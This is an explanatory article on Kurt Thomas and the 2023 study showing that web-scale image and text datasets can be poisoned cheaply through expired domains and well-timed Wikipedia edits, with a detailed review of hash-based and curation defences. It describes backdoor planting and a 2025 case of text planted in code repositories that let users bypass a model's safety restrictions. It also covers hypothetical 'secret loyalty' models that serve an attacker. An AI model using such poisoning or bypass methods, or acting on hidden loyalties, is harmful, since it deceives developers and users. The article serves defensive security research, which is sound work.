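# Kurt Thomas on data provenance and integrity for foundation model training

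## Kurt Thomas, the 2023 poisoning study and the trust behind crawled datasets

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data, much of it from the public web, and then adapt to many uses. Many developers download datasets that other people assembled from pages and pictures on millions of websites. Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in such data to change how the trained model behaves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could do this to datasets in everyday use. They estimated that poisoning 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two image collections with hundreds of millions of entries each, would cost $60.

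Kurt Thomas, eighth of the paper's nine authors, is a research scientist on Google's Security and Anti-Abuse Research team. According to his biography at USENIX, a computing association, he has worked on account hijacking, online harassment and intelligence from black markets, and received a doctorate from UC Berkeley in 2013. Much of his research measures how people abuse systems that are already running. One example on his Google Research profile page, *Kurt Thomas*, is a 2025 study of Gmail's malware filter, which Carlini co-authored. In that study, changing 13 bytes of a malicious file evaded the filter's file-type model in 90% of cases. The poisoning paper does not state who did which part, so its findings and opinions belong to all nine authors. It is the only title on poisoned training data among the 60 or so papers in the online bibliography *Kurt Thomas*. Thomas appears to have given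 no talks and written nothing else on the subject. Carlini presented the work at a machine-learning workshop, in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*.

### The question earlier work had skipped

The literature on poisoning was already very large in 2023, and nearly all of it assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. Researchers then asked how much damage this could do, whether anyone would notice, how to defend against it and how to get round the defence. Carlini and colleagues instead asked whether anyone could get a chosen example into the data in the first place. In the slides for a talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and almost no real attacks, which he blamed on a habit of studying an attack's potential impact before studying whether it was possible.

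Earlier experiments had found that poisoning as little as 0.001% of an uncurated dataset could be enough for some purposes, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. The remaining obstacle was getting the poisoned data into the dataset, because an attacker who put poisoned pages on the web would have had to guess which parts of the web the dataset's makers were going to collect. The study showed how an attacker could avoid guessing, since some datasets come with a public list of the addresses that every future user will download from, and others copy their sources on a predictable schedule.

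The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw in any established defence. Thomas and his co-authors replied that the protection was missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade", and that three more datasets had come out without it after their preprint appeared. They compared the situation to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that still succeeds because programmers do not always apply the known defence. Both sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether finding a known defence unused is an interesting discovery. Developers can set that dispute aside and check whether the dataset they are using has the protection.

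### Provenance and integrity

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Data integrity means that data have not changed since a stated time. Official usage mixes the two. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US agency NSA and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, borrows an intelligence-community definition in which integrity is the degree to which data can be trusted "due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its fit with business rules. That definition narrows to the absence of unexpected change only for data being moved.

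The narrower sense is more useful because either property can hold without the other. A dataset entry that records a picture's address, its caption and the web crawl it came from has decent provenance, but the file at that address may have changed since the crawl. Now suppose a stranger downloads all the pictures on such a list and posts them as a bundle with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the bundle changes. Anyone who takes the bundle can confirm that it is intact since the stranger made the hash, but can't tell who fetched the pictures, when they did so, or what they left out or added.

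A dataset can have both properties and still be bad. If a picture was already harmful when somebody first recorded and fingerprinted it, the record will be accurate and the fingerprint will match. The NSA and its partners give a similar warning about content credentials, which are cryptographically secured notes on a media file's origin and edits. They say the credentials help in judging authenticity but cannot establish that the content is true.

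### Lists and stored copies

Large datasets reach their users in two forms. In one, the distributed dataset, a maintainer publishes a list of pairs (url_i, c_i), where url_i is a web address and c_i is a label or caption. The maintainer looked at the content x_i at that address at time t_i. A client, the person or organisation that downloads the dataset to train a model, visits the address at a later time t′_i and receives x′_i. The list alone does not ensure that x′_i equals x_i.

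In a centralized dataset, a curator collects the content at time t_i and publishes that copy, called a snapshot, for everyone to download. Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl work this way. Later changes to a web page cannot alter an existing snapshot, so the vulnerable period is just before t_i.

Snapshots are often impractical for image datasets, though they seem safer. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a list of 5.85 billion captioned images issued by LAION, a non-profit research organisation. The addresses and captions take up about 800 gigabytes, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that the images would take up several hundred terabytes. The LAION team declined to offer an archive because of the size. On one of his slides, Carlini answers "you don't" to the question of how one distributes a dataset of 5 billion images.

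Copyright is another reason to publish links rather than images, since LAION does not own the pictures. In *Questions, answered*, LAION describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet", says it discarded the photos after scoring them, and argues that European and German law permits anyone to publish such collections of links for research.

Privacy is the most awkward reason for distributing lists of addresses instead of stored copies, because the property that helps protect it also makes poisoning possible. Schuhmann and colleagues advise people who find sensitive data about themselves to ask the hosting site to delete it, after which it drops out of LAION-5B automatically, since the dataset contains only the address. But whoever later controls that address can also replace the picture in every future download. A stored copy would prevent the replacement but keep the unwanted photo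 in circulation. Lists are likely to stay for this reason alone. Carlini and colleagues accept this, calling conversion to stored copies the simplest defence but setting it aside as unrealistic.

### One picture from crawl to training run

Schuhmann and colleagues include a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair" among their printed samples. It would have reached a model roughly as follows.

Common Crawl's software visited a web page and stored a record of it, including the address of an image and its alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud for people who cannot see the image. LAION's scripts extracted the address and alt-text from these records, estimated the text's language and saved both in a database. One of roughly 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the image from that address. LAION then discarded pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes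 of image data.

The next filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. A pair passed if the cosine similarity between image and caption was at least 0.28 for English captions or 0.26 for all others. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. For each remaining pair, LAION published a row with an identifier, the image's address, the caption, the image's height and width, the similarity score, and two automated scores for watermarks and unsafe content. It did not keep the raw image. A client could compare a few of these values with the image it later downloads, but a match would not establish that the image is the same one.

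LAION did the filtering between September 2021 and January 2022 and released the list from the end of March 2022. A client who wants to train on it runs a downloader, usually img2dataset, to fetch the listed content. Ten machines running img2dataset can get through all 5 billion addresses in about a week. The software requests the address, takes what the server sends that day, resizes it and packs it with the words "Green Apple Chair", ready for training.

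Common Crawl's crawler fetched the page, LAION's worker fetched the picture at another time, and the client's downloader fetched whatever was there months or years afterwards. The model learns only from that last download, which nobody at LAION has looked at.

### Whom the client has to trust

A developer's first task with any dataset of this sort is to write down who could have changed it. Carlini and colleagues identify four parties on whom clients rely, mostly without saying so. For the chair they would be these:

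| Party | In this example | What the client trusts it to do | Must it be honest for the study's defences to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | LAION | Give every client the same list, with accurate captions | Yes |
| Curator | Common Crawl | Give every client the same snapshot, and keep malicious edits out of it | Yes |
| Downloader | img2dataset | Fetch each address faithfully and carry out any checks | Yes |
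| Website | The picture's host | Go on sending the picture that the maintainer saw | No, if the client checks a hash |

The last column follows from the paper's threat model, which defines what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker has little skill or money but can read the public list and change the content behind a small number of addresses. They have no inside knowledge and cannot add or remove addresses or change captions, so they could replace the picture captioned "Green Apple Chair" with any other, but the caption would stay the same. The threat model also assumes that maintainers, curators and downloaders behave honestly, that clients do not compare what they download with what the maintainer saw, and that curators need some time, Δ, to notice a malicious edit. It excludes breaking into websites and tampering with unencrypted traffic, although either would only make the attacker's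 job easier.

Websites are the weakest of the four, if only because there are so many. The entries in LAION-400M point to 5.6 million domains, and no client can know who runs them all. Split-view poisoning exploits this trust by changing the content at a listed address after the maintainer saw it and before a client downloads it. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because domain names expire and anyone can buy them. A client can reject the substitute by checking it against a hash of the original image, but the hash only detects changes made after it was computed.

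Trust in a curator fails through frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker edits crowd-sourced content, such as a Wikipedia article, just before the curator takes a snapshot. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. The paper's remedies give reviewers more time or make the snapshot schedule harder to predict, so they still need a curator who can recognise a bad edit, and Common Crawl has none. NSA and its partners conclude that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data should not use it until some infrastructure for trust exists.

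A maintainer can fail without any bad intent. LAION filtered its lists for illegal material before publication, yet in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that links to such material had got through, and LAION withdrew LAION-5B. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, omits 2,236 links that LAION found by matching entries against more than 16 million fingerprints of known illegal images and addresses, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Integrity hashes would not have caught this material, because the files were bad from the start and would have matched their hashes. Hashes also offer no protection when an intruder controls the maintainer's systems, if they come from the same systems as the list. Carlini and colleagues allow for a trusted third party to supply the hashes, which would at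 least split the risk.

The downloader gets the least attention of the four. When Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and logged the requests, 77% of the traffic carried the browser signature written into img2dataset. An intruder who altered that tool could reach most of the people who build image datasets from these lists, and could also disable the hash check. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the tool by default skips images whose websites send certain opt-out signals, but users can turn this off, so two clients with the same list may end up with different data even without an attack. Reconstructing a training set later therefore requires the version of the list, the version and settings of the downloader, and the date of the download.

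The four roles also overlap. Carlini and colleagues describe downloaders as tools that third parties often develop, but LAION's own team developed img2dataset, and its author, Romain Beaumont, is also an author of the LAION-5B paper. There is no sign of anything improper in that, but a developer who takes the list from LAION and downloads the images it points to with img2dataset is relying on the same group for both, so the two are not independent checks on each other.

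## Checking that downloaded data match what was indexed

### How much an attacker could have bought

Split-view poisoning relies on web addresses that a dataset's maintainer has listed and someone else can now take over. Carlini and colleagues measured how common these were in 2022 by looking up every domain name in ten image datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if none of the four found a record for it. They counted it as buyable if at least one registrar had it for sale in August, but excluded names held by squatters, which take longer to buy and cost more. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added up how many images someone could control for $1,000.

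| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Roughly how many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions 3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
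| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison, and PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, is consistent with that. Age is less predictive among the newer lists, since COYO-700M had a larger share on expired domains than CC-3M, which is four years older. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing the paper, and they checked it the same day. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The list had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of the first domains had lapsed in the meantime, so downloading the images on the day a list is released does not protect against poisoning.

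At Google Domains prices from July 2023, buying domains that host 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

### Who was still downloading, and whether anyone had attacked them

A poisoned URL does harm only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests from August 2022. They answered every image request with "not found", so nobody received altered data. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from web crawlers and other visitors that were not downloading the datasets. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images under their control, including one from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests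 to those domains were for listed images. For CC-3M, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another. The true number is probably higher, because the counting rule misses people who split a download across several machines and people who fetch only a subset, as most users of the largest lists do.

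Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so they also checked whether someone had. They looked for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain with more than 10 images. It belonged to a domain squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. When they compared exact hashes, they found two more candidates, but both still belonged to the same owners, who had let the registrations lapse, and the images differed only in their encoding. The squatter's advertisement is an accidental case of split-view poisoning, since anyone downloading the dataset would have received it with the old captions.

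The search of LAION-400M also found nothing malicious, but its evidence was weaker. Nobody had kept the original files, so Carlini and colleagues compared CLIP's numerical summaries of the images at release, in November 2021, with summaries of their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images, about 45% of the dataset, had changed by this measure, on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. They inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes. An attacker with a handful of cheap domains could easily have gone unnoticed among so many ordinary changes. A large, careless attack on either dataset now looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

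### What 1,000 replaced images did to a model

Earlier researchers had poisoned models that learned from 3 million images, and had let the attacker write the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain controls only the images, and the dataset may be over 100 times larger. To test whether control of the images is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some of the images.

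CLIP is trained to bring an image's embedding, f(x), closer to its caption's embedding, g(c). It classifies a picture by choosing the label k for which the cosine similarity between f(x) and g(k) is highest. The researchers took a label such as "apple", found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were hosted on domains for sale, and replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated image. Training should then move that image's embedding towards "apple". They did this for ten labels, choosing domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. They also took ten harmless images and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe, aiming to make the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP embeddings, flag the harmless images.

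The attack succeeded for 60% of the images in the labelling test and about 90% in the safety-filter test. Each attack replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset (the paper's appendix has one zero too many). Because training is expensive, the researchers ran all twenty attacks at once, so the model was trained on up to 20,000 replaced images, about 0.005% of the dataset.

Each test used only ten images, so six successes could easily have been four or eight. Each success also affected only one picture, which the experimenters had picked in advance, so the result is not evidence that so few replacements would damage the model in general. It does show that an attacker can succeed without controlling the captions. The lack of that control was the main reason to doubt that buying domains would work.

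### The hash check, step by step

Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer, or another trusted party, publish a cryptographic hash with every entry:

1. The maintainer downloads the content x_i from url_i at time t_i and computes h_i = H(x_i), where H is a function such as SHA-256. The published entry becomes (url_i, c_i, h_i).
2. The client's downloader later fetches x′_i from the same address and computes H(x′_i). It has to do this on the raw file, before resizing or any other processing.
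3. If H(x′_i) = h_i, the downloader keeps the entry. Otherwise it discards it.

The hashes need little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for every entry in LAION-5B would add about 190 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of the size of the list.

A match means the client has the same bytes the maintainer hashed, because nobody knows how to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. It is not evidence that those bytes were harmless when the maintainer hashed them.

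The date of the hash therefore matters. LAION finished filtering the images for LAION-5B in January 2022 but did not compute the hashes until March 2023, in response to the poisoning study. It had not kept the raw images, so it presumably had to download them again. If so, anyone who took over a listed domain and replaced its images during those 14 months or more would have had the replacements hashed as the originals.

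CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images, is better in this respect. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DataComp*, 2023) downloaded the images to filter them, and released the list with SHA-256 hashes from the start. But its addresses and captions come from web crawls as old as 2014, so some images may have changed before they were downloaded.

Carlini and colleagues report that LAION used SHA-256, but LAION describes MD5 hashes of the images, and the img2dataset instructions on PyPI give MD5 settings for LAION-5B. MD5 is an older function, and people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. They have to make both files, so someone who buys a domain after the images were hashed cannot make a file that matches the hash of someone else's image. Someone who controlled the address before the hashing could have prepared a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same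 hash, then swapped them later. This attack is far-fetched for most purposes, but the maintainer of a new list has no good reason to use MD5.

### What the check costs

Carlini and colleagues could measure how many images a hash check discards from CC-3M because they had the files from its first download in 2018. They fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The check therefore discards 1.8 million images that were still online and leaves a third of the original dataset.

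Nearly all of the 1.8 million changed images were probably harmless. Websites re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, or upload sharper versions, all of which alter the hash. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 2,600 of CC-3M's images, so a strict hash check discards roughly 700 changed images for each one the attacker could have controlled.

It is less clear how much this would hurt a model. Carlini and colleagues call the reduced dataset far less useful, but they do not report training a model on the remaining third. Gadre and colleagues found that a smaller dataset can be better. Their best filter raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 6.9 percentage points compared with using all of CommonPool. But that kind of filter selects for quality. A hash check favors websites that leave their files unchanged, and there is no reason to expect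 those sites to have better images, so a developer who checks hashes before filtering will have fewer good images to choose from.

Text is even harder to match. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) provide an index of 122 million documents from German university websites and a tool for fetching the sources. In a test in August 2026, 56% of the PDFs they could still download were identical to the archived files, which amounted to 23% of all PDF entries. They identify each document by a hash of its extracted text, which should tolerate more changes than a hash of the file, because a web page's layout can change while its words stay the same. But they reproduced the exact text for only 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDFs. The archive goes back to 2012, so this is a hard test, but a client who insisted on exact matches could train on only a small fraction of the documents.

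### Why perceptual hashes do not solve this

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so checking it would keep many of the 1.8 million images. COYO-700M includes one for every image. But because perceptual hashes are designed to give many different files the same value, an attacker can slightly alter a harmful image until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues cite several published attacks of this kind and conclude that a perceptual check would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

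That may be a little too harsh. In their experiment, the researchers put one unrelated image behind 1,000 captions, and a perceptual check would have rejected most of those swaps, along with the squatter's advertisement. To get past it, an attacker would have to adjust the image separately for each of the 1,000 originals. The published attacks suggest that this is feasible, but the researchers did not try it, and they list looser checks as future research. For now, a perceptual hash is a reasonable way to catch accidental changes, but it would not do much to stop an attacker who knows it is being used.

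A client could also discard a changed image only if its domain has changed owner since the list came out. Carlini and colleagues used this pattern to search for real attacks, but did not test it as a defence. It would probably keep most of the images that changed harmlessly. But the client would have to look up millions of domain registrations, and it would miss an attacker who broke into a website instead of buying its domain.

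### Who adopted the check

Publishing hashes achieves little if the downloader doesn't check them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already had cryptographic hashes before the study. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one script per dataset verified the hashes. The PubFig script required a separate step to do so.

They wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the time of the final paper, six had added hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also wrote an optional check for img2dataset and stored backup hashes on Google's cloud for datasets where they had the original files or something close to them. Three datasets released after their preprint, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes, and in each an attacker could have bought control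 of at least 0.01% of the images for $1,000.

CommonPool is the exception among the later releases. It includes hashes, and Gadre and colleagues cite the poisoning study by Carlini and colleagues as the reason. Carlini and colleagues thank two of CommonPool's authors, Romain Beaumont and Ludwig Schmidt, among others, for discussing defences. So they exaggerated slightly when they told their reviewers that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection.

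The reviewers had objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, but programmers can prevent SQL injection without giving up much, while a hash check would have removed most of CC-3M. They give a better answer at the end of the same reply, explaining that LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Standard protection was missing partly because it does not suit data that honest websites keep changing. This is a weakness in an established defence, which the reviewers said the paper had failed to find.

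### How things stand in 2026

LAION's current list still supports the check because it contains a hash of each image file as well as its address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. In 2024, LAION also used the hashes for something nobody had planned, removing links to known illegal images without opening the images. *RE-LAION-5B* adds that hash comparison lets only previously checked images into a rebuilt dataset, but this holds only if the client switches the comparison on. The Hugging Face page where LAION distributes the safer English version showed 4,269 downloads of the list in a month in mid-2026, but it had no dataset card, where instructions usually appear.

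By default, img2dataset still does not compare hashes. According to PyPI, version 1.47.0, the current release in October 2026, computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every raw file but compares it with the maintainer's hash only if the user names the column to check. The documentation offers this check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also reject some good images. Users who accept the default settings end up with SHA-256 hashes and resized images, so they cannot check them against LAION's MD5 hashes later without downloading everything again.

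Links in these lists also keep breaking. In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million entries, for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). They could not download 21.4% of the images, and 1.5 million of the failures were on websites that no longer existed. Some of those domains may well be for sale, and a buyer could serve different images from the same URLs. A client could detect the substitution by checking the downloaded images against CommonPool's hashes.

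Newer datasets often build on older lists, and the image hashes can get lost in the process. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, released new captions for about 490 million images from CommonPool, LAION and other collections. Their list of released materials includes caption hashes but mentions no image hashes. LAION's hashes likewise once covered only the text of the address and caption. An outsider who takes over an expired domain can replace the images but not that text, so such hashes can't reveal the change. About two-thirds of the 490 million images come from CommonPool, so a careful client may be able to recover the hashes for those images from the original list.

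A few maintainers avoid the problem by hosting the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this partly because other people could change the content behind a link, and notes that a list of links would need regular monitoring to be as stable. Its maintainers also cover the cost of downloads, which would otherwise fall on the museums and other public institutions that host many of the images. Hosting is easier with 12 million public-domain images than with billions of images that belong to other people.

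## What curators can do when content keeps changing

When a curator publishes stored copies, as the makers of Public Domain 12M do, the main risk is that a page already contains a bad edit when the curator copies it. Hashes do not help with that. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that agencies in seven countries co-signed in March 2026, warns that hashes verify data against the source and do not reveal changes made before publication.

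### How a short-lived edit becomes permanent

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and offers complete snapshots instead, so people who train on Wikipedia generally use those. An attacker can exploit this by editing an article just before a snapshot, which is called frontrunning. The snapshot keeps the edit even after volunteers undo it on the live site. The attacker has to time the edit carefully, because half of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues measured came within about five minutes of the edit.

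At the time of the study, it was easy to predict when the snapshot software would read a given Wikipedia article. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several processes each worked through a block of articles in order of ID number, at a similar speed every time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports. Using this information and the public edit history, the researchers made predictions that were accurate to within about an hour on average. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

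### Where the 6.5% comes from

The most accurate test would have been to vandalise articles and time the response, which the researchers considered unethical. They made no edits at all. They collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reversions by the words that editors use in their comments, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. They then estimated what share of malicious edits would reach a snapshot if an attacker made one edit to every article:

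A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ_i (1 − p_i) · m_i

D is the set of articles, and a is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted snapshot time. The term p_i is the probability that someone reverts the edit to article i before the latest time at which the software could have read the page. The term m_i is 1 if the attacker made the edit before the earliest such time, and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of a, the result is 6.5%. Both terms assume the worst case for the attacker, which is probably the main reason the result is so far below 32%.

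The 6.5% is best understood as the average chance that a single edit gets through. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, someone would have to edit every article in about a day, and Carlini and colleagues expect rate limits and IP bans to stop anyone well before that. But an attacker who targets only twenty articles needs far fewer edits and can try again after a reversion. The estimate also leaves out bad edits that nobody noticed, because the researchers could only time the ones that somebody undid. In their 2025 guidance on AI data security, the NSA and its partners write that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which presents a deliberately low estimate as a maximum and omits the caveat about bans.

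The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset for training multilingual models. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their timing is more predictable. The low figures may understate the risk. Where people edit rarely, the edit history gives only a rough idea of when the software read each page, and the method produces a very low estimate whatever the real risk is, as it did for Slovak and Slovenian. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do.

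### Random order or a waiting period

Both remedies that Carlini and colleagues propose force attackers to keep a malicious edit on a page for longer than Δ, the time editors need to notice it.

Curators can have their software read the articles in random order. An attacker then can't predict when an article will be read, and has to keep the edit in place for the whole run to be sure it is collected. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the run takes 24 hours, the chance that the software reads the page during those 2.5 hours is 2.5/24, or about 10%, so about 90% of articles are protected.

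That leaves 10% exposed. This should be compared with the 32% of reversions that took more than an hour, since that is roughly how often a well-timed edit would survive under the old procedure. On that basis, random order would cut an attacker's chances by about two-thirds. The current 6.5% figure comes from a different method, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10%.

The true benefit may be a little smaller, because the 2.5-hour average probably omits some of the slowest reversions. In the same data, a tenth of reversions took more than a day, which would bring the average to at least 2.4 hours even if all the others were instant.

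The other way is to take the snapshot, hold it before publishing, and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Curators leave out everyone else's edits from this period, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete or revert good text. Extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share caught from 50% to 90% of the bad edits that someone eventually reverted. The share of all bad edits caught would be lower, because some are never reverted.

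A waiting period seems the better remedy. It works even if everyone knows the schedule, and a model developer loses very little by getting Wikipedia a day later. Unlike random order, though, it requires the curator to decide which moderators to trust.

Neither remedy helps much with pages that few people watch, and attackers can choose those pages, or languages with few moderators. The 90% figure for random order also assumes that the attacker does not use extra accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it. Some edits may look fine to moderators but still affect a model trained on them, and a longer wait would not help with those.

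Wikimedia data suggest that a one-day waiting period may be too short for many of its sites. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted about 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis and years. Editors had undone 55% of them within 48 hours and 70% within 30 days, while 13% had lasted more than a year. These figures cover every kind of reversion, so they are not comparable with those for vandalism on the English Wikipedia. The 30 wikis with the largest share of edits reverted in a later month than they were made were all Wiktionaries, where many of these reversions are probably routine maintenance. Still, a curator choosing a waiting period should look at each wiki separately.

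### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish them once a month instead of twice and to introduce a new export, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. It marked the old files of full page text and history as deprecated, but had no plan to drop the pages-articles file, which contains the current text of articles. In August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page still listed the snapshots as monthly.

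The stated reason for the new export is reliability. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a move to a newer data pipeline that would let the engineers guarantee a level of service. Neither ticket mentions poisoning, random order or a waiting period.

A monthly schedule gives attackers half as many opportunities, but a bad edit now stays in the newest snapshot for a month instead of less than three weeks. The start date is no harder to predict. If the new export captures every page as it stood at one moment, randomizing the page order would no longer help, and a waiting period would be the only useful defense.

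Clients could protect against short-lived edits even if Wikimedia never changes its procedure. The new export includes each page's history, so a client could take the newest revision of each article that had stood for a week without being reverted. This would take more work than using the current text, since the English Wikipedia alone has over 1.3 billion revisions by xcollazo's count, but it should be manageable for a company that can afford to train a foundation model. Nobody appears to have tested how much good text it would lose.

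### Web crawls and agreement between sites

Most web pages have no moderators or revision history. A general crawl such as Common Crawl has no trusted first copy to compare with, and an honest page may change by any amount between two visits. A waiting period helps little if nobody will correct the page in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that clients could rely on agreement between websites, for example by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. They compare this to reaching consensus in a blockchain, and leave the details to future work because the right rule depends on how the developer processes the data.

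The weakness is that the sites may not be independent sources. One person can own hundreds of domains, and the study found expired ones at low prices. Honest websites also copy from each other. A false sentence in Wikipedia can spread to sites that republish its articles, and a count of websites would then make it look widely supported. A useful rule would have to count independent origins, which requires provenance information that a crawl lacks.

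Such a rule would also discard a lot of good data, since many accurate pages contain something that no other site has. And it has to run before developers remove repeated text (deduplication), because that step deletes the copies the rule counts.

*AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to the report, users could then use the planted text to bypass the model's safety restrictions. Pliny posted the text directly, so he didn't need to buy a domain or time an edit. A rule that counted repositories might not have stopped him, since one person can open as many as they like.

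### Public logs of what everyone received

The defences so far assume that maintainers and curators are honest and that nobody has broken into their systems. For the longer term, Carlini and colleagues propose public logs modelled on certificate transparency, which web browsers rely on. When you visit a secure website, your browser checks a certificate that a certificate authority issued to the site. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a false certificate to an impostor. Authorities therefore record certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they did not request.

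A dataset's maintainer would log every entry (url_i, c_i, h_i), meaning each address with its caption and hash. A client would check the list it received against the log. If an intruder gave one company a special version of the list, that version would not match. Outsiders could also search the log for wrong captions and expired addresses. A curator could log a snapshot in the same way, and the developers of a downloader could log each release, so that nobody could slip an altered version to a few users.

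This would be an improvement on hashes that come from the same server as the list. But a log only shows that everyone received the same data. A poisoned list would still pass if the maintainer gave it to everyone, and so would a Wikipedia snapshot with a bad edit in it.

Logs are also useful only if people read them. Website owners have a strong reason to look for false certificates in their names. It is less clear who would look through billions of captions, although the owners of listed websites could at least check their own entries.

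Permanent logs also create a privacy problem. LAION had to remove links to illegal images from its lists, and a public record of every entry would have kept those links available. A maintainer could avoid this by logging only one hash per release. Clients could still check that they all had the same version, but outsiders could no longer search the log for errors. Carlini and colleagues did not build a log or discuss this trade-off.

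### Insiders at the developer

Public logs cover data only until the developer receives it. An employee who can edit the training set after that can bypass every earlier check. IAPS treats this as part of the wider problem of AI integrity, which means keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorised changes to their behaviour. It considers the most serious case to be a secret loyalty, where a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. IAPS thinks current models are not capable enough for this, but future ones may be.

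IAPS recommends filters that detect poisoned content in training data, and auditable records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. To limit what insiders can do, it recommends strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. It considers all of these methods underdeveloped and doubts that market incentives will fix that. It wants the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These would give developers better evidence about their defences than a checklist would.

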